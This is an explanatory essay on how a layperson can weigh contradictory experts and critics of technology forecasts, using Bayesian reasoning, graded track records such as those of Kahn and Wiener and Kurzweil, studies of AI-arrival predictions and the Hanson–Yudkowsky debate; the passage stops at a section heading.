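In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He considers five kinds of evidence: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with each, how other experts rate them (including their qualifications), their interests and biases, and their track records.

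Experts' interests are often the easiest thing to find out about them. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may have chosen to study their better drugs. But as with the paid battery forecaster, an unfavourable conclusion from a company-sponsored study is much more informative than a favourable one.

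A bias that a whole field shares is harder to detect. If battery researchers all exaggerate their results to attract funding, someone who consults ten of them will hear the same exaggeration from each.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because laypeople can check some predictions without understanding how the expert made them. Few people can calculate whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether one happens. But laypeople often can't find out an expert's record, and then they have to rely on weaker signs, such as how the two sides argue.

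### What winning a debate shows

Goldman distinguishes two ways an expert's argument can justify a layperson in believing its conclusion. The justification is direct if the layperson can see that the premises are true and that they support the conclusion. This is rare, because a layperson can't check most of what experts say to each other. The justification is indirect if the layperson infers from the way one expert argues that this expert knows more than her opponent and is therefore probably right.

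Suppose the forecaster replies to every objection the critic raises, while the critic never manages to answer the forecaster's evidence. A listener can't tell whether the forecaster's replies are sound, but the best explanation for this pattern may be that she has more information about the battery or better ways of using that information. Goldman calls her advantage in the debate "dialectical superiority" and treats it as real but inconclusive evidence of expertise.

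The inference has two steps and loses strength at each. Suppose the more expert side wins in this one-sided way in 30% of debates and the less expert side does so in 10%. A listener who began with no idea which side was more expert should then be 75% confident that the winner is. But the more expert side can still be wrong. If it is right about the disputed point 70% of the time, the chance that the winner is right is:

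0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%

Debating skill makes a win even weaker evidence of who is right. If coaching lets the less expert side win like this in 25% of debates instead of 10%, the chance that the winner is right falls to 52%.

Goldman uses "dialectical superiority" to mean more than skill in debate, but a layperson may be unable to tell the two apart. A quick, smooth answer suggests that the speaker has considered the point before, but a well-coached witness can sound just as fluent. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outperform genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters.

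One side may leave points unanswered for other reasons. A critic who raises thirty weak objections in an hour will hear replies to only a few, and a forecaster who ignores a blog post may just be busy. A written exchange is a better test because both sides have time to find their best replies. Listeners can also check the parts that need no expertise, such as whether a laboratory report the forecaster cites exists and concerns the right cell.

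### Counting the experts who agree

Suppose that four engineers support the critic's claim that the membrane will overheat. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that their support may be worth no more than the critic's word alone. If X is the critic and Y is one of the engineers, Y's agreement adds something only if:

P(Y agrees | X makes the claim and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X makes the claim and it is false)

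An engineer's agreement with a critic is evidence that the critic is right only if she is more likely to agree when he is right than when he is wrong. If she would agree 80% of the time in either case, her agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds nothing. If she would agree 80% of the time when he is right and 40% when he is wrong, the ratio is 2. She can meet this condition by running a separate test or by checking the critic's reasons for flaws he missed.

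In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) replies that the principle behind this argument isn't true in general, and that Goldman's proof of it depends on an illegitimate assumption. He gives a qualified defence of siding with the view that more experts hold.

People who copy an expert can still provide evidence if they are good at choosing whom to copy. Suppose a listener gives the overheating claim a 50% chance, and thinks it equally likely that the critic is right 90% of the time and that he is right 50% of the time. When the critic asserts the claim, its probability rises to 70%. The listener then learns that an engineer who knows the critic's work, but has never looked at the membrane, has decided to believe whatever the critic says. If the engineer would do this for 80% of good critics and 20% of bad ones, the probability rises to 82%. More followers like this could bring it closer to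 90% but never above, because they are evidence only about the critic. As Goldman says, they add nothing for a listener who already knows how reliable the critic is.

Coady finds some truth in Goldman's principle and explains it with economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people decide one after another and can see what others chose before them. If the first two investors back the battery, the third may reasonably ignore her own doubts and follow them, and so may the next hundred. Together, all these investors provide only as much evidence as the first two did.

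### The case for giving up

Levy argues that philosophers should stop looking for rules that tell laypeople which expert to trust. He thinks laypeople lack the expertise needed to apply Goldman's five kinds of evidence properly. For example, to judge whether scientists agree for good reasons, an outsider must know how much scientists ought to rely on one another. A biologist accepts much of evolutionary theory on trust, and that is normal science rather than herd behaviour. In long disputes, both sides usually have people with excellent credentials, and each side accuses the other of bias and disputes its track record.

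Levy thinks people use this kind of evidence to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor, and someone who trusts a news channel will trust its guests. This works well for people who already trust the right sources and badly for everyone else. Armstrong and colleagues are also pessimistic, because they know of no evidence that people can reliably choose between competing experts.

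Levy's argument is strongest where someone sets out to deceive, because a deceiver can imitate every sign of expertise. It also explains why the signs fail in long disputes, since an obvious difference in expertise would usually have settled them early. But listeners to a forecast need only a likelihood ratio, not certainty about whom to trust, and they can set it close to 1 when the signs are easy to fake. Someone who has no idea whether the critic's objection is sound can give it a 50% chance. If a sound objection would return the battery forecast to its 25% base rate, the forecast then falls from 70% to about 48%.

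### Judging the argument without the name

People who notice one good quality in a person tend to assume the person has others, which psychologists call the halo effect. A famous physicist may therefore seem convincing about battery sales. The news can make this worse. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, Time (2025) describes how experts gain authority when news outlets quote them, while the outlets gain authority by quoting experts. Yet journalists often lack the competence to judge what experts tell them.

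Armstrong and colleagues recommend judging a non-expert's prediction without knowing who made it. A reader who already knows can imagine that the author was the Archbishop of Canterbury, the investor Warren Buffett or the Unabomber, and check whether the argument seems equally good each time.

The same method works for experts, although their reputations still matter when a listener can't check the whole argument. The listener should judge the argument first and then allow for the author's expertise on the disputed step. Anyone who starts with the author's reputation is likely to count it twice, because a good reputation also makes the argument look better.

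### When expert judgement is reliable

How far to trust an expert depends heavily on the task. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, noticed that researchers who studied decisions and researchers who studied thinking had reached different conclusions about how good experts are. Shanteau attributed the disagreement to the fields each group had examined. The decision researchers had looked mainly at fields concerned with behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while the researchers who studied thinking had looked mainly at more static fields, such as physics.

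He listed ten features of a task that help experts perform well. The table applies them to forecasting a technology decades ahead and to looking for faults in someone else's forecast.

| Feature that helps experts | Long-range forecasting | Finding faults in a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The subject stays the same | No | Yes, once the forecast is in writing |
| The decision is about things, not behaviour | Only in part, since buyers and rivals matter | Depends on the disputed step |
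| Experts agree on what they are looking at | Often not | Usually, for figures and test results |
| The problem is fairly predictable | Rarely | For calculations and known physics |
| People expect some errors | Yes | Yes |
| The task is repetitive | Rarely | Often |
| Feedback is available | After years or decades | Soon for some faults, late for others |
| Objective analysis is possible | In part | For calculations and known physics |
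| The problem splits into parts | Sometimes | Usually |
| Decision aids are common | Some models exist | Models and checklists exist |

Armstrong and colleagues compared forecasts of AI's arrival with this list and found only one clearly favourable feature, which was that people expect errors. An expert can help by splitting the problem into parts. Armstrong and colleagues also note that experts are often better at building a model than at predicting the outcome themselves, so asking for the model may be more useful than asking for a date.

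Feedback is probably the most important of the ten. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that people become experts through experience only if they get immediate and accurate feedback, which is possible only if the task is predictable. They cite the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, who discuss chess as an example of real skill. Chess masters can recognize an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns at a glance and need about a decade of serious play to learn them. A chess player usually finds out within hours whether a plan worked, but someone who makes a first twenty-year forecast at 30 won't know how it turned out until 50.

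Specialists probably have the greatest advantage on problems that are neither routine nor completely open-ended, as *The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts' and novices' judgments* argues. In its experiment, experts working on a moderately ill-structured problem used fewer pieces of information than novices, chose more revealing ones and made more accurate judgements. Finding faults in a forecast is often this kind of problem. A good production engineer would ask early on whether the pilot line's costs include the failed cells, which might never occur to a novice.

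Fault-finding provides better feedback than forecasting for some faults but not others. If the critic says that the forecaster added up the costs wrongly or misread a test, other people can confirm it within days. But if he says that costs will stop falling or that carmakers won't want the battery, he is making a forecast too, and he will wait as long as she does to find out who was right.

Even with quick feedback, critics learn only whether a fault is real, and they may never learn whether it mattered to the outcome. Suppose an experienced critic finds genuine faults in 80% of the forecasts that fail and in 60% of those that come true. A listener who is 70% confident in the battery forecast, and learns only that the critic has found a genuine fault in it, should lower that confidence to 64%. The critic may be an expert on errors in the cost figures but have no special ability to predict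 whether the battery will arrive.

### The reverse expert-opinion test

Armstrong and colleagues distrust new objections to the claim that AI will be dangerous, because so many earlier objections have failed. They call this reasoning a "reverse expert-opinion test", and a listener can apply it to any forecast.

The rule of succession gives a rough idea of the test's strength. If ten objections to the battery forecast have all failed, the next has a 1/12, or 8%, chance of being sound. An objection that would return the forecast to 25% if sound should then lower it only from 70% to 66%. But if the ten were versions of the same objection, they count as one failure. A different objection then has a 1/3 chance of being sound and should lower the forecast to 55%.

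It also matters who decided that the earlier objections had failed. In Armstrong and colleagues' example, the people who pointed out flaws in the objections were defending the claim. Suppose a forecast's defenders reject every bad objection and half of the good ones. An objection that had a 50% chance of being good before they rejected it still has a 33% chance afterward. If a neutral judge had rejected it instead, and that judge rejects every bad objection but only 5% of the good ones, the chance would be about 5%.

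The critics may also have been weak. Some of the failed objections to the claim about AI came from question-and-answer sessions at conferences, where people have little time to think, and the best-informed sceptics may never have taken part. Ten such failures are a reason to distrust the next question from the audience, but a much weaker reason to distrust an objection that a specialist has worked on for a year. Insiders can also be wrong to dismiss a critic, as AI researchers partly were with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in the 1960s.

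Finally, a forecast may survive objections because it is too vague to refute. For example, "new batteries may transform transport" is consistent with any outcome. A listener should check whether the defenders have changed the forecast in response to objections. The objections succeeded if the defenders answered each one by weakening the forecast, say from "within ten years" to "within twenty" and then to "eventually".

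The test is therefore mainly a reason to wait until others have examined a new objection. Their verdict can soon outweigh the earlier failures. Suppose specialists would find the flaw in 90% of unsound objections and would never reject a sound one. If the new objection survives their scrutiny, its chance of being sound rises from 8% to 48%.

### Questions for both sides

A listener can put the same questions to the forecaster and the critic:

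- Which step do you disagree about, and what experience do you have with that kind of problem?
- When you are wrong about such things, how soon do you find out?
- What is the best reply to your argument, and what is wrong with it?
- Who has checked this point independently and agrees with you?
- What do you gain if people believe you?
- What would show that you are wrong?

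## Track records of technological forecasters and their critics

Goldman thought that track records might be a layperson's best evidence about experts, because some predictions, such as the date of an eclipse, turn out clearly right or wrong. Technological forecasts are much harder to score, because many are vague, some can't be checked for decades, and graders usually know how things turned out. A few researchers have still graded long lists of old forecasts. Their results give a rough idea of how often such forecasts come true, but much less idea of how often critics are right.

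### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the military strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes how Richard Albright had eight people with experience in science and industry rate each forecast independently in 2002. A rating of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 3 meant "not yet", and 5 meant that the judge wondered what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45% of the forecasts met Albright's standard for accuracy, an average rating of 2 or better.

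The judges gave some of their best ratings to forecasts of widespread computer use in business and satellite broadcasts received directly at home, and some of their worst to forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. They disagreed most about vague forecasts, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. They may have meant that they expected 90–95 of the innovations to arrive, or only that nearly all had a good chance of arriving. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations with odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities of 17% to 83%, so anything on the main list should have had a chance above 83%.

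The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, shows how costly that confidence was. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If Kahn and Wiener gave every innovation 90%, their score was:

0.45 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.55 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.45

Someone who admitted ignorance by giving every innovation a 50% chance would have scored 0.25. A critic who gave every innovation a 10% chance would have scored 0.37, which is better than Kahn and Wiener's score but much worse than 0.25. Kahn and Wiener's overconfidence therefore doesn't justify equally confident denials.

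Someone in 1967 who knew this record should have read Kahn and Wiener's "very likely" as about 45%. The record doesn't provide a likelihood ratio, because that also depends on how often they left out innovations that did arrive. It also doesn't show how hard the forecasts were. Muehlhauser points out that nobody in 1967 asked other experts for probabilities on the same 100 innovations, so there is no baseline for comparison.

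### Many scores for one futurist

Several people have graded Kurzweil's forecasts, and their scores differ widely. Armstrong and colleagues split the forecasts for 2009 in his 1999 book into 172 statements. Nine volunteers assessed the statements in random order, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. Of their 531 assessments, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false". They couldn't decide in 11% of cases.

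A second group of volunteers, from the website Youtopia, was harsher, rating 30% of the statements true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false, according to *Assessing Kurzweil*. Armstrong and colleagues trust this result less because the assessments were neither blind nor in random order. Kurzweil commissioned reviews of his own, in which he scored 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147.

An admirer of Kurzweil cited a Wikipedia list of his predictions as evidence of an 86% success rate. The blogger Dan Luu checked the list and put the rate at 7%.

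| Who graded Kurzweil | Which forecasts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers he commissioned | 108 predictions | 94% |
| Reviewers he commissioned | 147 predictions | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | The same statements for 2009 | 30% |
| Luu | The Wikipedia list | 7% |

The two groups of volunteers graded the same statements, so differences between the lists can't explain the gap between their results. Anyone who quotes a forecaster's success rate should therefore say who graded the predictions and what counted as a success. The 42% is probably the most useful of these figures, because it came from several graders whom Kurzweil didn't choose and who fixed their method in advance.

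Whether 42% is good depends on how surprising the statements were in 1999. Armstrong and colleagues consider it impressive because many of the statements were specific. One was that people would harvest unused computing power over the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain. They admit that how hard a prediction was is very difficult to judge in hindsight, since a prediction that came true tends to look obvious. They are less impressed by Kurzweil's opinion of his own record, which suggests that he doesn't learn much from his mistakes. They would therefore trust his model of steadily improving computers more than his personal judgement.

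A large number of statements can also make a record look more informative than it is. Kurzweil derived many of his from the same idea, that computing would keep improving exponentially, so they tended to succeed or fail together. Statisticians correct for this with a formula for the effective number of independent cases:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of statements and ρ is the average correlation between them. If ρ were only 0.1, the 172 statements would provide about as much evidence as 9 or 10 independent ones. Adding thousands more from the same book could never raise the equivalent number of independent statements above 10.

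### What good forecasters had in common

Luu wanted to know which forecasting methods work, and started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing the sample himself. Every futurist whose predictions he could grade did badly. Patrick Dixon scored 10% and Michio Kaku 3%, while others made predictions too vague or too distant to grade. Luu had to rely on memory to find people with better records, which he admits could bias the comparison. Among them, the programmer Steve Yegge scored 50% and the economist Bryan Caplan 100%.

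Luu concludes that the accurate forecasters mostly knew their subject in depth and learned from earlier errors, while the poor ones applied a few big ideas to everything. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year annually within ten years. Life expectancy in the United States was rising by about 0.2 years a year, and growth was slowing. A critic who checked the figures in 2001 could have objected then, without waiting to see whether the forecast came true.

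This conclusion is plausible, but Luu chose the successful forecasters because they had succeeded. Many people with deep knowledge of computing may have made failed forecasts that nobody remembers. Luck can also produce impressive records. If a thousand people answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about 31 will get all five right. Someone who hears only from those 31 is likely to think they are brilliant forecasters.

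Caplan's perfect score matters most for judging critics. According to Luu, Caplan got it largely by betting against other people's bad predictions and otherwise making very conservative ones. That takes skill if he can tell which predictions are bad, but anyone who denied all of Kaku's predictions would have been right about 97% of the time without knowing any physics.

### When experts predicted human-level AI

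For years, people cited Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) as evidence that experts are no better than anyone else at predicting technology. The study used a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which included a date for the arrival of human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. Gaps of fifty years between the dates were common.

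In the study, 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. The two sets looked nearly identical when plotted, and both resembled a set of 15 older predictions that had already failed. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life, which contradicts the popular joke that researchers always expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death.

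The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake, as Armstrong and Sotala agree. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column identifying experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently treated the "expert authority" column as a list of experts, but it recorded whether a prediction rested on unexplained expert judgement. An expert who gave reasons could therefore be counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and several others appeared in both groups, because they had made more than one prediction.

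Grace's post includes a replacement analysis by Armstrong that groups the forecasters by occupation. "AGI researchers" here are people working specifically on artificial general intelligence, a machine with broadly human abilities.

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

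The groups now look different, although Armstrong warns that the data are very sparse. A difference between their predicted dates doesn't show which group was more accurate, and the AGI researchers' optimism could have led them into the field rather than come from their expertise.

The correction undercuts the claim that experts and non-experts predict alike, but it doesn't prove that experts predict better. Sotala (2016) argues that the study's broader conclusion still holds: experts are poor at predicting when AI will arrive, because they still disagree widely, many past predictions failed, and research on expertise gives little reason to expect skill at this task. The disagreement is good evidence, because forecasters whose dates are fifty years apart can't all be close to the truth. The 15 failures are weaker evidence. Nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so every prediction whose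 date had passed by then had to be wrong, and any correct predictions were for later dates.

### What short-range accuracy cannot show

More recent tests fix the questions and collect probabilities before the outcome is known, which prevents most of the problems with Kurzweil's scores. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 80 experts on catastrophic risks and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions. When the institute later scored the questions whose deadlines had passed, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July.

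A critic can't discredit a forecast of fast AI progress just by citing forecasters with good general records, because the people with the best records underestimated that progress most. But their errors don't justify believing every bold forecast about AI. Questions about AI benchmarks tend to resolve the same way, as Kurzweil's statements did, so several underestimates may amount to only one or two independent mistakes.

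It is even harder to infer from short-range questions who is right about events decades away. Suppose a technology has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year. A critic who says it won't arrive within one year has a 95% chance of being right, but that falls to 60% for ten years and 21% for thirty. He may build an excellent record on one-year questions simply because most things don't happen in any particular year, and then be badly wrong about the long run.

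Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 and 2019 come from the same book, so they allow a rare direct comparison. Thirty-four volunteers assessed 105 statements about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false, 52% false and 10% undecided. The share of true or weakly true assessments thus fell from 42% for the 2009 forecasts to 24% for those made ten years further ahead. Different volunteers assessed the two sets, so the drop isn't exact, but it is a reason not to apply someone's ten-year record to a twenty-year forecast.

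Raters unanimously judged five of the 2019 statements false, all of them about lifelike virtual contact between people. The best-rated statement was that a human underclass would still be an issue, which is easier to get right than a new technology. Timing also affected the score. Two statements, that most teaching and most meetings would be remote, were false in 2019 and arguably true a year later. Kurzweil was right that the technology would allow this, but a pandemic caused the change.

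A forecaster whose predictions always come true late can still be useful if the delay is predictable. If everything in Kurzweil's book happens ten years late, its predictions for 2019 should mostly be true in 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he expected, they should mostly be true in 2039. A reader who knew which pattern held could correct Kurzweil's next forecast. So far there is little evidence of a regular delay, and some of his forecasts may never come true.

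### Famous denials that failed

Most stories about critics' records concern three physicists and inventors who dismissed something shortly before it happened. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, called the idea of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine". Soon afterwards Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility", and three years later he built the first nuclear reactor. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew in 1903.

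Yudkowsky and the philosopher Toby Ord have both used these cases to argue that leading scientists' confident denials deserve limited trust. The cases show that such denials can be wrong, but not how often, because people chose cases where the denial was wrong.

If experts made 1,000 confident denials and only 1% were wrong, an author looking for three failures would have ten to choose from. The author could also easily find three if 50% were wrong, so three examples barely help to distinguish reliable critics from useless ones. Three failures would be much stronger evidence if the denials had been drawn at random, because all three would fail one time in eight if half of all denials were wrong, but only one time in a million if 1% were.

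The individual stories are also less clear than they sound. When someone asked Fermi what he meant by "remote possibility", he said ten percent. Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so Fermi may have been well calibrated. Wright's remark is known from a speech he gave in 1908, after he had become famous for proving it wrong. He may have misremembered or embellished it, and even if he did say it at the time, he may have spoken out of frustration rather than made a considered forecast.

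Szilard had his idea so soon after Rutherford dismissed atomic power because he was reacting to that dismissal. Rutherford may also have suspected that atomic power was possible and wanted to discourage people from pursuing it because it was dangerous. If so, his statement shows that people can't always trust what experts say in public, but it doesn't show that he was bad at forecasting.

Defenders of the examples have good answers to some of these criticisms. Rutherford couldn't have known that his speech would prompt the discovery, which makes technology look even less predictable. And a listener who takes "remote possibility" to mean one in a thousand is misled whether the expert misjudged the odds or only described them poorly. In Fermi's case, a 10% chance of a chain reaction was easily enough to justify research on the eve of a world war, but a "remote possibility" sounded like something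 to ignore.

They can also reply that a small sample is very informative to someone who starts with no idea of the answer. For example, a person who has never used grams can learn roughly how much sweets weigh by weighing one. But this works because the sweet is typical and nobody picked it for being unusually heavy.

A better defence starts from a limited set of cases. If aeroplanes and nuclear energy are among the 100 most important technologies in history, and both took nearly everyone by surprise, then at least 2% of those technologies did. Picking these two because they were surprising can't make that figure too high, since any surprises among the other 98 would only raise it. But some of the surprise at nuclear weapons came from wartime secrecy. The British, German and Soviet governments had their own programmes and would have been less surprised than the public.

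Finally, defenders can rightly object that a clever reader will find an excuse for almost any failed denial. The remedy is to apply the same standard to failed forecasts. Kahn and Wiener could say that they never claimed to predict the future, and their book does contain a disclaimer to that effect. A fair count also includes successful denials. Hardly anyone remembers the people who said in 1967 that humans wouldn't be hibernating by 2000, because people seldom repeat stories in which nothing happens.

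### Scoring the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky is a better test of a critic, because both wrote at length before the outcome was known. Yudkowsky forecast that a single AI system might improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world within weeks or hours. Hanson replied that progress would come from many contributors and spread across the economy. That central question is still open, but they also disagreed on several smaller points.

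The forecasters and their critics rarely gave probabilities for these points, so Brier scores can't be calculated. Readers can instead ask whose followers would have been more surprised by later events.

| Disputed point | What happened | Whose view did better |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson thought Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, was a promising route to AI, and Yudkowsky thought it hopeless | Systems that learn from ordinary text far surpassed it | Yudkowsky |
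| Yudkowsky expected AI before computer copies of human brains, and Hanson leaned slightly the other way | AI advanced much faster | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Yudkowsky doubted that AI systems could easily share what they had learned | Developers routinely reuse parts of one model in another | Hanson, though some dispute it |
| Yudkowsky expected improvements to one AI system to stay with that system | Most developers adopted similar designs, so improvements spread | Hanson |
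| Yudkowsky expected clever algorithms to matter much more than computing power | Progress depended on enormous increases in computing power | Hanson |

Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps from 1996. On other points, both Yudkowsky and Hanson can claim support. Yudkowsky thought that AI could do without most of the knowledge people have accumulated, and AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games. Hanson thought that this knowledge was essential, and language models learn from much of what people have written.

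Hanson leads the table by three points to two, but the two points about sharing both follow from his expectation that AI designs would become more alike. Counting them as one would level the score. Someone who considers computing power the most important issue of the period will prefer Hanson, while someone who thinks Cyc reveals Hanson's basic view of intelligence will prefer Yudkowsky.

Informed readers disagreed about the debate for these reasons in the comments on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), an online post which complained that Yudkowsky implied he had a good record when he had hardly any record to check. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, thought Yudkowsky had been clearly better on how fast AI would progress and on whether general methods would beat specialized ones. But he thought nine people taking over the world with AI looked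 even less likely than it had at the time, because leading projects had become so large and expensive.

Another commenter, Habryka, replied that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released its language model GPT-2, and perhaps 60 for GPT-3. Ten months later a third commenter, Zack Davis, counted almost 300 names on the list of contributors to GPT-4. The two sides made progress on this point because they had found something they could count. Habryka accepted the count as evidence against his view, though he still expected small groups to stay close to the leaders.

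Hanson's record also shows that a sceptic's cautious extrapolation can produce a forecast that is far too slow. He had asked researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability in the past 20 years and extrapolated from their answers. One estimate for reasoning by analogy was 5%, which implies 400 years for the whole distance at a constant pace. In 2022 Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten puzzles of the kind used in that research, and it got only one wrong.

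Davis made the most important objection to this exercise. He agreed that language models had falsified one of Hanson's claims, that AI would be able to use Cyc well before it could use ordinary writing. But he argued that deciding years later whose worldview was "less surprised" differs from checking a track record, because people can rationalize their side's surprises almost as easily as they rationalized its views. The same objection applies to the table above. It is reasonable evidence that neither man was hopeless at forecasting, but it doesn't justify trusting one much more than the other.

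### Nobody has scored rebuttals

No published dataset appears to score a representative set of rebuttals of technological forecasts by how much a listener should have believed them, although researchers have graded forecasts and authors have collected denials that failed. There are therefore no proper statistics to support the claim that critics of new technology are usually wrong, or the claim that they are usually right.

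A critic who rejected every graded forecast would have been right about 55% of Kahn and Wiener's innovations. The same critic would have agreed with 46% of the volunteers' assessments of Kurzweil's statements for 2009 and 67% of those for 2019, counting both "false" and "weakly false" as agreement. Rejecting all of a futurist's long-range forecasts is thus a fairly good bet. But it doesn't help a listener who already starts from a low base rate, because that base rate includes the same failures.

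Among sceptics, Rodney Brooks comes closest to having a proper record. On 1 January 2018 he published a table of dated predictions about technology, and he has reviewed them every year since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) includes sections on what he nearly got wrong and what surprised him. Few critics do as much. But he marks his own work, as Kurzweil's reviewers in effect did, and his predictions are his own forecasts rather than replies to particular people.

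His experience also shows that long-range forecasts are difficult to score, because a question that seemed important when it was written can become irrelevant before it has an answer. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he announced that he would stop updating the long tables but would still review three groups of technologies each year. Fewer of the predicted dates remained, and many technologies had developed in directions nobody had expected in 2018.

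A useful dataset would record what listeners believed before and after each rebuttal. Suppose a rebuttal lowers a listener's confidence in the battery forecast from 70% to 40%. The listener's squared error then falls from 0.49 to 0.16 if the battery fails to arrive, but rises from 0.09 to 0.36 if it arrives. Averaging such changes over several hundred disputes would show whether rebuttals usually improve people's beliefs, and which kinds help most. A single dispute can't show this, because a sound objection may lower confidence in a forecast that comes true anyway.

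### Turning a record into a weight

Until someone collects such data, a listener has to judge each critic by whatever record is available. The percentage of correct answers is a poor guide, as Caplan's perfect score suggests. Suppose two critics have each judged 100 forecasts, of which 20 came true. Anna denied all 100, so she was right 80% of the time. Ben denied 60 of the 80 that failed and 5 of the 20 that came true, so he was right 75% of the time.

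Anna has the better percentage, but her denials contain no information. She would have denied the battery forecast whatever its merits, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 70%. Ben denied 25% of the successes and 75% of the failures, so his denial has a likelihood ratio of 1/3 and lowers the probability of the battery forecast to 44%. Judging a critic therefore requires knowing both how often he accepts forecasts that come true and how often he rejects those that don't.

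Real critics have rarely judged 100 forecasts. Suppose Carl has judged only four, and he correctly denied three that failed and accepted one that succeeded. Taken literally, he never denies a forecast that comes true, so his denial would lower the battery forecast to zero. Nobody should believe that on the basis of one success. The usual remedy is to shrink a short record towards the average for similar people:

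estimated rate = (k + m × a) ÷ (n + m)

Here k is the number of forecasts the critic denied, n is the number he judged, a is the average critic's rate of denial, and m is the weight given to that average, measured in number of forecasts. The formula applies separately to forecasts that failed and forecasts that succeeded. The rule of succession used earlier is the special case where a is 1/2 and m is 2.

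The right value of m depends on how much critics differ. If they are all about equally good, a few results say little about any of them, and m should be large. If some are brilliant and others hopeless, results matter more and m should be small. When s is the standard deviation of the true rates among critics, a common estimate is:

m = a(1 − a) ÷ s² − 1

For an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, m is about 10. Suppose, purely for illustration, that average critics deny 70% of forecasts that fail and 50% of those that succeed, and that both averages are worth ten cases. Carl's estimated rates are then:

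- for forecasts that failed: (3 + 7) ÷ (3 + 10) = 77%
- for forecasts that succeeded: (0 + 5) ÷ (1 + 10) = 45%

The critic's denial has a likelihood ratio of about 0.59, so it lowers the battery forecast from 70% to 58%. If he had no record, the averages alone would lower it to about 63%, so his four correct judgements account for about five percentage points of the drop. If he kept up the same perfect record over 40 forecasts, his denial would lower the battery forecast to 39%.

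The average should come from critics who judged the same questions, because some questions are much easier than others. Carl deserves little credit for denying that people would hibernate by 2000 if every other critic denied it too. He deserves more if he accepted the forecast of satellite television when most people were sceptical. If nobody else answered his questions, the listener has to guess how difficult they were and should keep m large.

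The listener should also give past judgements less weight when they answered different kinds of questions from the present one. Suppose all of Carl's 40 judgements concerned software products due within a year, while the battery forecast covers ten years. There is no exact rule for how much less weight to give them. If the listener counts each as a quarter of a relevant case, the 40 judgements equal ten relevant cases, and Carl's denial lowers the battery forecast to 53% instead of 39%. The judgements should count for even less if they all relied on one assumption, such as that new products always arrive late.

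These weights apply when a listener knows only that the critic has denied the forecast. If the listener can check part of the critic's argument, the critic's record matters only for the rest. A record of correct denials is poor evidence about the rest if the critic was often right for bad reasons. It is more useful to know how often the critic's earlier objections were sound, including objections to forecasts that came true.

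## Combining better-informed and less-informed judgements

Suppose that after arguing, the forecaster still gives the battery a 70% chance and the critic gives it 20%. A listener who can't tell which of them is right has to combine the two figures into one, which statisticians call pooling. The right method depends on what each person knows, how accurate each usually is and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

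### Settle the arguments before pooling

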